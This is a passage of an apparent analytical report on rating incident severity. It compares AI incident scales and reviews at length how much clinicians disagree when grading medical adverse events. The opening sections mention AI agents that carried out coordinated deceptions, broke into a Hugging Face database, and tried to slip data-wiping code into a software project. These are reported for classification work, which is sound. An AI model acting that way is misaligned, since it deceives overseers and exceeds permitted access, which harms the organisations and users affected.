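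A rating on OpenAI's scale depends on why the agent acted as it did, which is harder to judge. IST thinks the agents in all three sets of incidents were focused on completing their tasks, not pursuing a broader goal. On that reading, the incident would be at Level 3. But a rater might call a series of coordinated deceptions a plan, and the written definition does not specify how broad a plan must be.

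If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had then wiped data at a few hundred companies, the event's rating would change on some scales but not on others. The OECD class would rise from a hazard to an incident, perhaps a serious one. The event might also become a serious incident under the EU's Act, although the Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale, and lawyers could dispute whether that exemption applied. IST's Level 4 would be easier to defend, because there would be measurable harm. But if nobody was injured and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the event would still not be a critical safety incident in California, and it would probably still be a Deviation on Apollo Research's scale. OpenAI's level would not change, because the agent would have done the same thing.

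### Should organisations use separate scales?

There is a good case for keeping the severity scales separate, because each serves a different decision. A regulator needs a clear threshold for deciding whether a company broke a reporting rule. A warning system has to react before anyone suffers harm. A company that monitors its agents wants to catch dangerous behaviour even if its first consequence is trivial. A combined scale would have to weigh all of these concerns in one number, and raters would probably disagree more about the weights than they now do about the separate questions.

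OpenAI's governance framework already separates two of these decisions. The company rates an incident's severity using its own operational definitions, then separately checks whether the law requires it to report the incident. This should prevent it from failing to report an incident just because the internal rating was low. A company would be wrong to report only its Level 4 events to California, because a death caused by a careless action might be rated only Level 3 internally.

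Organisations can keep their own scales and still share the facts behind their ratings. A single report could record most of the deciding facts in the table above, such as whether anyone suffered harm, whom the agent deceived and what stopped it. Each organisation could then work out its own rating from those facts, and an outsider could check it.

Knowing the level one organisation gave an event is not always enough to work out how another would classify it. IST placed both the Hugging Face break-in and the attempt on the software project at Level 2. The break-in involved about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's models over four and a half days and reached a live database, so it was probably an incident under the OECD's definitions, while the attempt on the software project was only a hazard.

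Raters with the same facts would still disagree sometimes, since they would have to judge how bad a near miss could have been, what an agent was trying to do, and whether to count a series of events as one incident. Some of the most useful facts will not be public. CalMatters (2025), a California news organisation, reports that the public cannot obtain the contents of SB 53 incident reports through records requests. Companies' trade secrets may be blacked out even in the copies that go to lawmakers and the governor. The state's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Unless that report describes individual incidents in some detail, outsiders will not be able to rate them on any other scale.

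## How much do clinicians disagree when they grade adverse events?

Two clinicians who grade the same cancer patient on the same day agree only moderately, even with a detailed shared rubric that dates from 1983. Hospital incident reports are the closest medical counterpart to AI incident databases, and the staff who rate harm in them agree about as much at best, and sometimes much less. There is far more evidence on medical ratings than on AI incident ratings, so the sources of disagreement are easier to identify in medicine.

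### How the CTCAE works

An adverse event is an unwanted medical occurrence in a patient under treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Cancer doctors once described and graded these events in their own ways, which made trials hard to compare. The US National Cancer Institute introduced a common standard in 1983, according to its *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*. Researchers, drug companies and regulators worldwide use the standard, now called the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). Trial doctors use the grades to decide when a dose is too high, so grading directly affects patients.

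A clinician first picks the term that fits the event, then a grade. In general, grade 1 is mild, grade 2 moderate, grade 3 severe but not immediately life-threatening, grade 4 life-threatening, and grade 5 a death related to the event. Each term also has its own grade descriptions. These three come from the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025):

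| Grade | Vomiting | Fatigue | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | needs no intervention | relieved by rest | 38.0 to 39.0 °C |
| 2 | patient starts intravenous fluids without a hospital stay, or needs other medical intervention | not relieved by rest, or limits tasks such as shopping and cooking | above 39.0 and up to 40.0 °C |
| 3 | patient starts tube or intravenous feeding, or needs a hospital stay | not relieved by rest, and limits self-care such as washing and dressing | above 40.0 °C for up to 24 hours |
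| 4 | life-threatening consequences | no such grade | above 40.0 °C for more than 24 hours |
| 5 | death | no such grade | death |

Clinicians grade a fever largely by the patient's measured temperature, fatigue by the patient's own account, and vomiting mostly by the treatment the patient needs.

The CTCAE has an explicit rule that a semicolon between two conditions means "or", so a patient who meets either one gets the grade. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels for AI have no such rule, which is partly why raters could defend both Level 2 and Level 4 for the same incident. Even with the CTCAE's rule, a patient who recovers after a rest but can't manage the shopping meets one condition for grade 1 fatigue and another for grade 2. Presumably the higher grade applies, but the introduction to the criteria doesn't specify this.

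The current version, 6.0, was released in July 2025. Version 5.0 remains in use because trials supported by the National Cancer Institute that started with it will finish with it, according to the institute's *CTCAE v6.0 Implementation FAQs* (2025). The institute expects to release version 7.0 between 2027 and 2030. Grades can change with the version, so anyone comparing trials has to check which version each one used.

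### Two clinicians, one patient

In the most direct test of the CTCAE, two clinicians separately saw each of 393 cancer patients during the same visit, 68 minutes apart on average, and graded seven symptoms. The ICC was 0.46 for vomiting, 0.50 for constipation and fatigue, 0.52 for nausea, 0.58 for diarrhoea, 0.69 for shortness of breath and 0.71 for neuropathy (nerve damage that causes numbness or pain). By Koo and Li's boundaries, agreement was poor for vomiting and moderate for the other symptoms. Agreement was about the same at follow-up visits.

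The two clinicians differed by two grades for 18% of patients with constipation, 15% of those with vomiting and 8% of those with nausea. A two-grade gap would probably change a patient's treatment. Since constipation is unlikely to change much in an hour, most of the disagreement must come from what the clinicians asked and how they interpreted the answers. Only 23% of the patients were in a treatment trial, so agreement may be better in trials, where clinicians grade more formally.

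Trained nurses and physicians can also disagree about which symptoms a patient has. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring differences in symptomatic adverse events assessment between nurses and physicians*, had four nurses and three physicians at a Chinese hospital assess the same 384 breast cancer patients on the same day. All seven had taken a course on grading and passed a test. The nurses recorded fatigue in 73.7% of patients and the physicians in 24.0%. The figures for diarrhoea were 49.0% and 14.8%.

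Liu and colleagues suggest that physicians concentrate on the effects of chemotherapy while nurses record any symptom. If so, the nurses were following the CTCAE more closely, because it counts adverse events whether or not the treatment caused them. A rater who gives an AI incident a low severity rating because the AI system played only a small part would be making the same mistake as the physicians.

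#### Reading notes instead of seeing patients

*Interrater Reliability in Toxicity Identification* (Fairchild, Tanksley and colleagues, 2020) studied two doctors who worked from documents, as raters of AI incidents do. The doctors, both senior trainees in radiation oncology, read the same 100 notes from weekly radiotherapy visits, typically about 200 words long. They marked each CTCAE symptom as present, absent or not mentioned, but did not grade the symptoms.

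The raters disagreed about at least one symptom in 93 of the 100 notes. Kappa was 0.59, and it rose to 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.71) after the researchers merged overlapping terms. A weighted kappa, which gave more weight to disagreements between "present" and "absent", was 0.59 after merging, but its confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 1.00, so the estimate is too imprecise to be very informative.

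These figures cover only the first step, identifying symptoms. A reviewer who misses a symptom can't grade it, so agreement on severity across all symptoms would probably have been even lower. The MIT tracker's two-step process has the same limit.

A third, more senior doctor settled the disagreements. The consensus agreed with one of the two reviewers at a kappa of 0.95 and with the other at 0.75. A consensus can therefore be nearly the same as one rater's opinion, which is a reason to publish each rater's original ratings alongside any consensus, including the one MIT used to test its models.

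#### Seventy-two specialists, four cases

Patients can describe their symptoms differently to two clinicians, and reviewers can overlook a line in a note. Huynh-Le, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Low Interrater Reliability in Grading of Rectal Bleeding*, largely removed both problems by sending radiation oncologists in the US and Canada the same four written cases of rectal bleeding after radiotherapy. The 72 specialists who completed the survey had the grading scales in front of them, and 47 had written or led a study that used these scales.

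Experienced specialists with identical information still did not agree well. Their ICC was 0.52 on version 4 of the CTCAE and 0.28 on a scale from the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a research network. The choice of scale seems to have mattered a lot, since the same specialists graded the same four cases on both.

### Hospital incident reports

Many hospitals ask staff to report events such as drug errors and rate the harm to the patient. As in an AI incident database, raters often have only a short account of what happened, and managers add up the ratings to decide where safety work is most urgent.

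The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a standard Harm Scale for these reports. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys in which hospital quality, risk and safety managers rated written scenarios. Kappa was 0.51 for version 1.1 of the scale in 2011 and 0.47 for version 1.2 in 2012. With each version, fewer than 60% of the managers agreed on a single rating in three of the nine scenarios. More experienced raters did somewhat better with version 1.2, with a kappa of 0.58.

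The revision changed which harm levels raters had trouble telling apart, but it did not reduce the trouble overall. Managers had difficulty separating "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm" with the old version, and moderate harm from mild or severe harm with the new one.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, gave nine similar scenarios to 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals. The survey drew on the AHRQ work, but its seven levels followed a different index, designed for medication errors. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for many raters, was 0.21. Based on the published counts, two nurses picked at random would have chosen the same level only about 36% of the time. The table shows how many nurses chose each level in four of the scenarios.

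| Level | Drug given at the wrong time | Allergic reaction to contrast dye | Mislabelled specimen | Surgery at the wrong site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss (two levels combined) | 64 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| No harm | 91 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Mild harm | 107 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate harm | 18 | 131 | 110 | 8 |
| Severe harm | 6 | 115 | 66 | 72 |
| Sentinel event (the error may have led to death) | 1 | 9 | 103 | 203 |

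The nurses disagreed most about the mislabelled specimen, which 110 of them rated as a moderate harm and 103 as a possible cause of death. A wrong label may only mean repeating a test, or it may lead to the wrong operation, so many of the nurses who chose the top level were probably rating what could have happened.

Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the levels, so it understates how closely the nurses agreed. With quadratic weights, the same counts give a coefficient of about 0.52, because most nurses who disagreed were only one or two levels apart. This is well above the 0.31 from MIT's two reviewers, but the scenarios ranged from a badly timed drug dose to surgery on the wrong part of the body. Raters agree more easily on the order of such different events, which raises the coefficient.

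Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) also found that nurses at a cancer centre were inconsistent when they rated ten scenarios with the two AHRQ versions. Lee and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.48 for that study, and suggest that the Korean nurses may have agreed less because they had less experience of rating harm. They also gave the Korean nurses no training in the scale, because they assumed the nurses had already received it.

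#### Agreement of 92.9% and a kappa of 0.12

Percent agreement can be misleading. For *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), general practitioners (GPs) read the medical records of 7,147 prisoners to look for avoidable harm. Two GPs independently reviewed some of the records. In a comparison of 3,447 cases, they agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm was present, but kappa was only 0.12.

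The gap arises because avoidable harm was rare, as severe incidents were in the first section. If the two GPs reported harm about equally often, the published figures imply that both found it in about 20 cases and just one of them found it in about 245. They therefore agreed on fewer than one in ten of the cases where at least one of them found harm. Almost all of the 92.9% agreement comes from records in which neither GP found any.

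The GPs judged whether avoidable harm was present, not how severe it was. Two doctors on the study team later agreed on a severity for each confirmed case, but McFadzean and colleagues do not report how often the two initially disagreed.

### Why clinicians disagree, and whether raters of AI incidents have the same problems

#### Vague words

Words like "moderate" mean different things to different people, and written definitions only partly reduce the disagreement. On the Korean nurses' scale, "severe harm" meant permanent harm that also required hospital care. In the contrast dye scenario, 115 of the 287 nurses chose "severe harm" and 211 recorded the harm as temporary, so at least 39 did both, contradicting the definition. They were probably responding to the everyday meaning of "severe".

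AI severity scales have the same weakness, especially for rights, discrimination and harmful content, where MIT's grid relies on adjectives.

The CTCAE ties many of its adjectives to a practical test, such as whether patients can dress themselves. No AI scale has an equivalent test for a loss of privacy or a violation of rights. Deaths and financial losses should be easier to rate consistently, as fever is, if the reports give the number.

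#### Grades that mix harm with something else

Under the CTCAE's definitions, a patient's vomiting can be grade 3 because a doctor started tube feeding. A more cautious doctor may start it earlier than a colleague would, so the grade partly reflects the doctor's habits. In the survey on rectal bleeding, Huynh-Le and colleagues found that specialists who favoured invasive treatment also tended to give higher grades. We can't tell from the survey whether their treatment preferences affected their grades, since specialists who thought the bleeding was worse would also have had a reason to choose stronger treatment.

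This problem is smaller for AI incidents because most of their severity scales describe injuries and losses, not responses. But Microsoft's scale for service failures reserves a level for problems that staff resolved during business hours, and a rater might treat a lawsuit or a fine as evidence that an incident was severe. Either would be weaker evidence than a hospital admission. Doctors broadly share standards for admitting patients, whereas the chance of a lawsuit depends heavily on the country and on whether the victims can afford a lawyer.

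Mixing real harm with potential harm is a more serious problem for AI databases. In *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, Mirza, Deyo and colleagues (2006) had three surgeons and an anaesthetist rate 141 events from brief written accounts, after three hours of group training. One scale, which followed the policy of the organisation that accredits US hospitals, deliberately did not separate actual effects from potential ones, or the patient's outcome from the quality of care. The average weighted kappa on that scale was 0.33, close to the figure in MIT's pilot. On a new 11-point scale that did separate them, the same four raters reached an ICC of 0.74.

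The comparison is imperfect because the two scales also differ in length and the researchers used a different statistic for each. But the difference is large, and CSET's first severity scale for AI incidents also mixed actual harm with near harm.

#### Thin records

Written records leave out facts and often describe the rest ambiguously. In an example from Fairchild and colleagues, a note says that a sore throat resolved earlier in the week, and a reviewer could mark the symptom as either present or absent. The GPs in the prison review found many records incomplete, with sparse entries and missing letters between healthcare teams. Staff may also have given care that nobody wrote down.

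This problem is worse for AI incidents. Clinicians have usually examined the patient before they write a note, and they write it for other clinicians. Information about AI incidents usually comes from news reports, and a journalist may not have spoken to the victim or had any reason to record how long an injury lasted. Database raters also can't question the patient when they are unsure about a grade, as clinicians often can.

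Sparse records make agreement easier in one respect. The clinicians who saw the 393 cancer patients each spoke with them separately, while two raters of an AI incident read the same articles. The AI raters may agree more often because they are missing the same facts. Comparing agreement in the two fields could therefore make AI ratings look better than they are.

The length of the list of terms also affects agreement. Version 5.0 of the CTCAE has 837 terms, and a reviewer could reasonably file bleeding after prostate radiotherapy under either inflammation of the rectum or rectal haemorrhage. An AI scale with 13 types of harm leaves much less room for this kind of disagreement.

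#### Symptoms only the patient can feel

Clinicians often miss or underrate what they can't observe. *The Association between Clinician-Based Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE)* (Atkinson, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared clinicians' grades with patients' own reports, and found moderate agreement at best. In one of the studies, of 66 lung cancer patients, weighted kappa was 0.71 for coughing up blood, 0.07 for nausea and 0.03 for insomnia.

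*The Japanese version of the National Cancer Institute's patient-reported outcomes version* found a similar pattern among patients for whom the clinician had recorded no adverse event. Of these patients, 87.5% also reported no vomiting, but only 34.3% reported no anxiety. Agreement can be better when clinicians grade something they can see. In *Expanding the Evidence-base for Clinician-Graded Dysphagia*, hospital and research staff used imaging to grade swallowing problems in 386 patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.70.

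Among the seven symptoms that pairs of clinicians graded, agreement was highest for neuropathy, which patients feel, and lowest for vomiting, which anyone present can see, so visibility doesn't fully explain agreement. Vomiting usually happens at home, so the clinician has to rely on the patient's memory of it and then grade it by treatment. Numbness from neuropathy tends to last, so the patient can describe it during the visit.

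The comparable harms in AI incidents are psychological harm, humiliation and emotional dependence on a chatbot. Clinicians can get better information from patients' own reports, and researchers designed a randomised trial to test whether seeing these reports improves agreement. Even so, the trial's protocol, *Evaluating the use of the EORTC patient-reported outcome measures*, states that there is no gold standard for grading adverse events. The victims of an AI incident may be anonymous or number in the thousands, and their experiences may vary widely, but the database usually needs one rating for all of them.

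#### Doubt over whether harm occurred

In the prison review, the study team checked 335 cases that the GPs had assessed and agreed with them on whether avoidable harm had occurred in 69.0% of cases (kappa 0.37). The GPs often reported harm where the team saw only poor care that hadn't injured the patient. McFadzean and colleagues had told the GPs to include anything suspicious, which probably increased the disagreement. The question also combined three judgements: whether the prisoner suffered harm, whether healthcare was responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it.

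CSET's annotators had the same difficulty with intangible harms from AI. An AI system's failure is often well documented while its effect on people is not, so raters may be tempted to grade the failure instead of the harm.

The kappa of 0.12 from the prisons doesn't apply directly to AI databases. The GPs searched ordinary medical records, most of which contained no harm, whereas an AI incident database includes only events that an editor has already accepted. But most types of harm in the MIT tracker don't apply to a given incident, so two raters could agree on most ratings, as the GPs did, and still disagree about most of the harms that either found.

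## Which remedies for disagreement have been tested in medicine?

Medical researchers have tried to improve agreement by writing criteria for each kind of event, training raters, giving them better information about the patient, adding reviewers, and having committees recheck the ratings. Giving raters better information has the strongest support, because a large randomised trial found that it improved agreement. Criteria written for one kind of event seem to improve agreement on that kind, but perhaps not on others. Two reviewers who discuss a case until they agree may still reach a different verdict from another pair.

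### Criteria for each kind of event

The general grades of the CTCAE don't suit newborn babies. Grade 3, for example, includes events that limit a patient's self-care, such as washing and dressing, which newborns can't do anyway. *Development of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* (Salaets, Turner and colleagues, 2019) describes how the International Neonatal Consortium, a group of clinicians, parents, regulators and drug companies, wrote a replacement. Its surveys and meetings involved 109 people.

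The first version was a generic table for grading any event by its effect on the baby's normal behaviour (such as feeding and crying), on basic functions such as breathing, and on the care the baby needs. Twelve observers used a draft of it to grade 19 written case reports. Kappa was 0.23 overall and ranged from −0.03 to 0.59 for individual events. The observers gave the three factors different weights, and individual observers did not weight them consistently.

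Salaets and colleagues then added examples of minor and major changes in care, such as a brief local treatment for minor and surgery for major. They also told raters to report the highest grade if the factors pointed to different ones. The framework that Gomez and colleagues tried on AI incidents had no such rule. Salaets and colleagues do not report testing the 19 cases again, so it is unclear how much either change helped.

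Specialists next wrote separate criteria for 35 common events. For convulsions, grade 1 is a single suspected seizure that stops without treatment. In grade 2, one drug controls the seizures for at least three days. In grade 3, they return within three days or need a second drug. Grade 4 covers life-threatening consequences, such as a need for ventilation. A rater can find most of these facts in the record without deciding what "major" means.

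#### Sixty real cases, graded from forms

Lewis, Terrin and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-rater reliability of the neonatal adverse event severity scale*, tested the finished scale under conditions close to those of an AI incident database. Twelve reviewers graded 60 events from a past drug trial, with four reviewers per event, using only the trial's report forms, which sometimes described an event in a single line. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.73), and all four reviewers chose the same grade for only 11 events.

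Only 3% of the variation came from reviewers being generally strict or lenient. Another 34% was residual, which includes disagreements about particular cases. Adjusting the twelve reviewers' grades for overall strictness would therefore have raised the ICC only from 0.63 to about 0.65 (0.63 / 0.97).

Reviewers were often unsure which table to use, and ten of the 12 used an unexpected one at least once, even though the file names indicated whether a case needed the generic table or a specific one. Pneumonia had no table of its own, for example, so some reviewers graded it with a table for sepsis. But reviewers used an unexpected table in only 23 of the 240 reviews. The ICC was 0.63 for events where all four reviewers used the same table and 0.56 for the rest, so most of the disagreement must have had other causes.

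Agreement was lower for serious events (ICC 0.55) than for non-serious ones (0.72), even though the forms for serious events gave much more detail. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the extra detail left more room for judgement. The serious events may also have covered a narrower range of grades, which would lower the ICC even if reviewers were just as careful.

#### Four hospitals, before and after

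Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues then tested the scale in intensive care units in Belgium, Canada, Japan and the United States (*Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, 2023). Two observers at each hospital independently graded 30 events using the general CTCAE grades. They then received the neonatal scale and a 30-minute training module, and graded 30 new events. The observers could see the babies and read their full records.

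| | Before: general CTCAE grades | After: neonatal scale and training |
|---|---|---|
| All events: same grade | 67 of 120 (56%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |
| All events: ICC | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Events with their own table: same grade | 50 of 85 (59%) | 57 of 86 (66%) |
| Events with their own table: ICC | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Other events: same grade | 17 of 35 (49%) | 19 of 34 (56%) |
| Other events: ICC | 0.70 | 0.32 |

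The overall gain is tiny because a large rise for events with their own table offset a large fall for the others. Observers using the generic table chose the same grade slightly more often than before, but their ICC fell, probably because when they disagreed, they more often differed by two grades. The rule about reporting the highest grade may have contributed, since an observer who notices one more sign of trouble can jump two grades.

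Salaets and colleagues report a statistically significant overall rise, with a confidence interval of 1.005 to 1.146 for the ratio of the two ICCs. That interval looks too narrow. The two phases used different events, and a standard approximation for two independent sets of 120 gives roughly 0.85 to 1.28, which easily includes 1, meaning no change. The rise from 0.65 to 0.80 and the fall from 0.70 to 0.32 are each a little more than two standard errors, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

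The study had no control group, so the new scale, the training and practice could each have contributed to any improvement. The ICC rose at the American and Canadian hospitals, stayed about the same in Japan and fell in Belgium, where agreement had been unusually high at the start. The researchers suspect that observers took extra care at first because they knew they were being studied, which would have hidden some of the benefit. The study measured agreement only between colleagues at the same hospital, who may have similar intuitions about severity.

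Later papers make the result look better than it was. Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data*, write that a context-specific scale and training raised the ICC from 0.66 to 0.80, but 0.66 covers all events and 0.80 covers only events with their own table. The ICC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for all events, and from 0.65 to 0.80 for those with their own table. Allegaert, Salaets and colleagues (2024), in *The neonatal adverse event severity scale*, quote 0.66, 0.69 and 0.80 correctly but leave out the fall to 0.32.

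### Training and structured questions

The best evidence on training comes from studies of the modified Rankin Scale, which grades disability after a stroke from 0 to 5, with 6 for death. Tvrda, Mavromati and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the properties of traditional and novel approaches*, pooled earlier reliability studies and found an average kappa of 0.56 before standardised training became common and 0.69 afterwards.

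Training probably accounts for only part of this gain, because many of the later studies also used newer ways of questioning patients. In the studies that kept the standard interview, the median kappa was about 0.5 for six groups of untrained raters and 0.6 for six groups of trained ones, calculated from the review's data. These groups also differed in their patients and hospitals, so even this smaller gap may not be due to training.

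Training doesn't guarantee agreement. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, gave 30 physicians standardised training and asked them to judge from the same 319 case reports whether medical care had caused each patient's poor outcome. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, and individual physicians blamed medical care in 7% to 68% of the cases. Differences in general strictness mattered a great deal here but little in the neonatal study, perhaps because these physicians had to judge causes and had no criteria for each type of event.

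Structured interviews give every rater the same questions to ask. Seven studies in the review by Tvrda and colleagues compared a standard interview with a structured one. Kappa was higher with the structured interview in five of them and lower in two. Some of the differences were large. Kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.74 in one study and fell from 0.72 to 0.34 in another.

One structured method, the Rankin Focused Assessment, reached a kappa of 0.94 across two studies. But Tvrda and colleagues cite it as an example of a new method with poor validity. Raters using fixed questions may agree simply because they all miss the same things.

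Tvrda and colleagues judged 14 of the 46 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias and saw signs that studies with poor results had gone unpublished. Some studies didn't report how experienced the raters were or whether they had worked independently. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a 44-item checklist to make such reports more complete.

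### Better evidence for the rater

The only large randomised trial of a remedy tested whether clinicians agree more when they can see the patient's own answers to a questionnaire. Wintner and colleagues enrolled cancer patients at 11 hospitals in ten countries and analysed 1,013 of them. Each patient answered 46 questions about 17 symptoms. Two clinicians then saw the patient separately on the same day and graded the symptoms with the CTCAE.

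For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the clinicians saw the answers on screen next to the grades, with red bars marking scores above a threshold. For the other half, they saw only the CTCAE definitions. The clinicians received no training in grading or in interpreting the answers.

The ICC was significantly higher with the patients' answers for 13 of the 17 symptoms. The largest gain was for memory problems, from 0.465 to 0.641, followed by irritability and poor concentration. The ICC did not change significantly for pain, fatigue or neuropathy, and it fell for diarrhoea. The paper's abstract lists rash instead of fatigue among the unchanged symptoms, but the detailed results show a small but significant gain for rash. Nine of the 13 gains would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 17 symptoms.

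| Symptom | ICC without answers | ICC with answers | Same grade without answers | Same grade with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory problems | 0.465 | 0.641 | 72% | 73% |
| Anxiety | 0.581 | 0.690 | 60% | 68% |
| Vomiting | 0.638 | 0.769 | 88% | 89% |
| Fatigue | 0.596 | 0.632 | 60% | 65% |
| Pain | 0.801 | 0.796 | 69% | 68% |
| Diarrhoea | 0.758 | 0.692 | 84% | 85% |

The methods section describes these as ICCs for the average of two ratings, but the published counts of agreement match ICCs for a single rating. For pain rated without the patients' answers, for example, the published ICC is 0.80, and the counts imply about 0.81 for one rating and 0.89 for the average of two. The trial's ICCs can therefore be compared with those for the neonatal scale, which are also for a single rating.

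#### Why the ICC rose when exact agreement didn't

The proportion of patients who received the same grade from both clinicians rose significantly for only two symptoms, anxiety and poor concentration. It hardly changed for memory problems, yet the ICC for memory rose the most, because the ICC depends on how much grades differ between patients as well as on how often the clinicians agree.

Without the patients' answers, both clinicians put 282 of 512 patients (55%) below grade 1 for memory, meaning no problem worth grading, and 78 (15%) at grade 1. With the answers, they put 230 of 501 (46%) below grade 1 and 114 (23%) at grade 1. They agreed about as often as before, but more often that the patient had a problem.

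The size of each effect can be estimated from the published figures, if every gap of "two or more" grades is counted as exactly two:

| Memory problems | Without answers | With answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between patients | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Variance from disagreement | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| ICC | 0.18 / 0.39 = 0.465 | 0.31 / 0.49 = 0.641 |

The ICCs come from unrounded variances. If the disagreement alone had shrunk, the ICC would have risen to about 0.51. Most of the gain came from greater differences between patients' grades. The clinicians saw the answers of randomly chosen patients, so the two groups of patients probably had similar memory problems, and the clinicians who saw the answers were better at telling patients apart.

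By the same arithmetic, the ICC for diarrhoea was lower with the answers because the variance between patients was lower. Both clinicians agreed on grade 3 or 4 for seven patients in the group without answers and for only one in the group with them. A few severe cases can raise an ICC a lot, so the lower ICC may reflect which patients ended up in each group. Wintner and colleagues suggest instead that diarrhoea is already fairly objective to grade, and that clinicians may have differed in how they used the extra information, but the variance from disagreement was slightly lower with the answers (0.11 against 0.13).

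#### Limits of the trial

The same clinicians rated patients in both groups, so seeing some patients' answers may have changed how they questioned the others. If so, the measured benefit would be too small. But both clinicians saw the same red bars, and some of the extra agreement may come from grading the bar instead of the patient. Without an independent measure of the patients' symptoms, the trial could not distinguish better judgement from shared reliance on the screen.

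For most symptoms, most agreed ratings were below grade 1. The trial therefore provides good evidence about noticing mild and moderate symptoms, but little about distinguishing severe symptoms from life-threatening ones.

### Extra reviewers

The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on how the two ratings are combined. Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009), in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*, studied reviews of 4,272 Dutch hospital records. Two physicians read each record separately and decided whether an adverse event had occurred. They discussed any disagreements, and a third reviewer decided those they couldn't settle.

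Before discussing a record, the two physicians in a pair agreed at a kappa of 0.64. A second pair repeated the whole process for 119 records, and the two pairs' final verdicts agreed at a kappa of only 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45). Zegers and colleagues conclude that two reviewers who use a consensus procedure are no more reliable than one.

The comparison doesn't prove that the discussion made the verdicts worse. The abstract gives no figure for how well single physicians from different pairs agreed on the same 119 records, and those records may have been harder than average. Partners may also have shared habits that another pair did not. Discussion did have one benefit, which is that a second reader can catch events that the first one missed. Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues reported in 2008 that the physicians found 592 and 621 adverse events separately and 663 after discussing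 their reviews.

Agreement within a pair of reviewers doesn't show that other reviewers would give the same ratings. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers at a Canadian hospital judged patients' poor outcomes in overlapping pairs. Their kappas were between 0.14 and 0.33 at first, and between 0.62 and 0.76 when they rated the cases again. The second ratings may have been more reproducible, or the three may just have learned one another's views. Only a new group of reviewers could show which. The same doubt applies to the consensus labels in MIT's pilot, which all come from one pair of reviewers.

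A committee doesn't always reach the same judgment when it reviews a case again. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a hospital's review committee re-examine 50 records of deceased patients. The two assessments agreed at a kappa of 0.64 on whether an adverse event had occurred, but only 0.32 on whether it might have been preventable.

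#### Combining ratings without discussion

The alternative is to keep the ratings independent and then average them or take a vote. With the variance shares that Lewis and colleagues reported, the ICC would rise from 0.63 for one reviewer's grade to about 0.77 for the average of two reviewers' grades and about 0.84 for the average of three. The figures for averages are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the reviewers' errors are independent.

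Forster and colleagues used their 30 physicians' ratings to estimate how many reviewers must attribute an outcome to medical care before one can be 95% confident that care caused it. Since nobody knew which outcomes care had caused, they fitted a statistical model that inferred each physician's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. They estimated that it would take three of three reviewers, four of five, or six of ten. Two reviewers could not provide that much confidence even if they agreed. The model can't detect a mistake that most physicians share, so these estimates are probably optimistic.

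### Adjudication committees

Many drug trials have a central committee recheck what the local doctors reported, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received. Tvrda and colleagues include a 2013 study of the stroke disability scale in which raters agreed more with central adjudication than with standard assessment. Kappa was 0.59 versus 0.48, and weighted kappa was 0.86 versus 0.70.

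*Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (Sluis, de Jonge and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger example, from a trial of three drugs in nine European countries. Local investigators interviewed patients 90 days after a stroke. Three trained adjudicators then independently graded a recording of each interview, and the trial used the median of their grades as the official result. Among 1,117 surviving patients, the median matched the local investigator's grade in 74.2% of cases, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.92.

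The three adjudicators had the same recording and the same training, but they were unanimous for only 54.9% of patients and gave three different grades for 3.8%. The median grade alone doesn't show this disagreement.

Committees tend to confirm events that are hard to mistake more often than events that require judgement. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* compares seven trials in which committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported cardiovascular deaths but only 62% to 88% of hospital admissions for heart failure. According to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, committees and local doctors agreed with a kappa of 0.79 on the cause of death in one trial and 0.74 on major bleeding in another.

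*Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* reports on a stroke trial in which adjudicators rechecked 1,473 serious adverse events. They rejected only 29 as not being serious adverse events, but they agreed much less with the local doctors on whether the treatment had caused an event (weighted kappa 0.31). The trial's safety results were still the same with either set of labels.

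In *Impact of Outcome Adjudication in Kidney Disease Trials*, a committee rejected a quarter of the reported major events caused by diseased arteries, but the estimated effect of the treatment barely changed. Before adjudication, treated patients had 0.80 times as many events as those who received a placebo, and afterwards they had 0.83 times as many.

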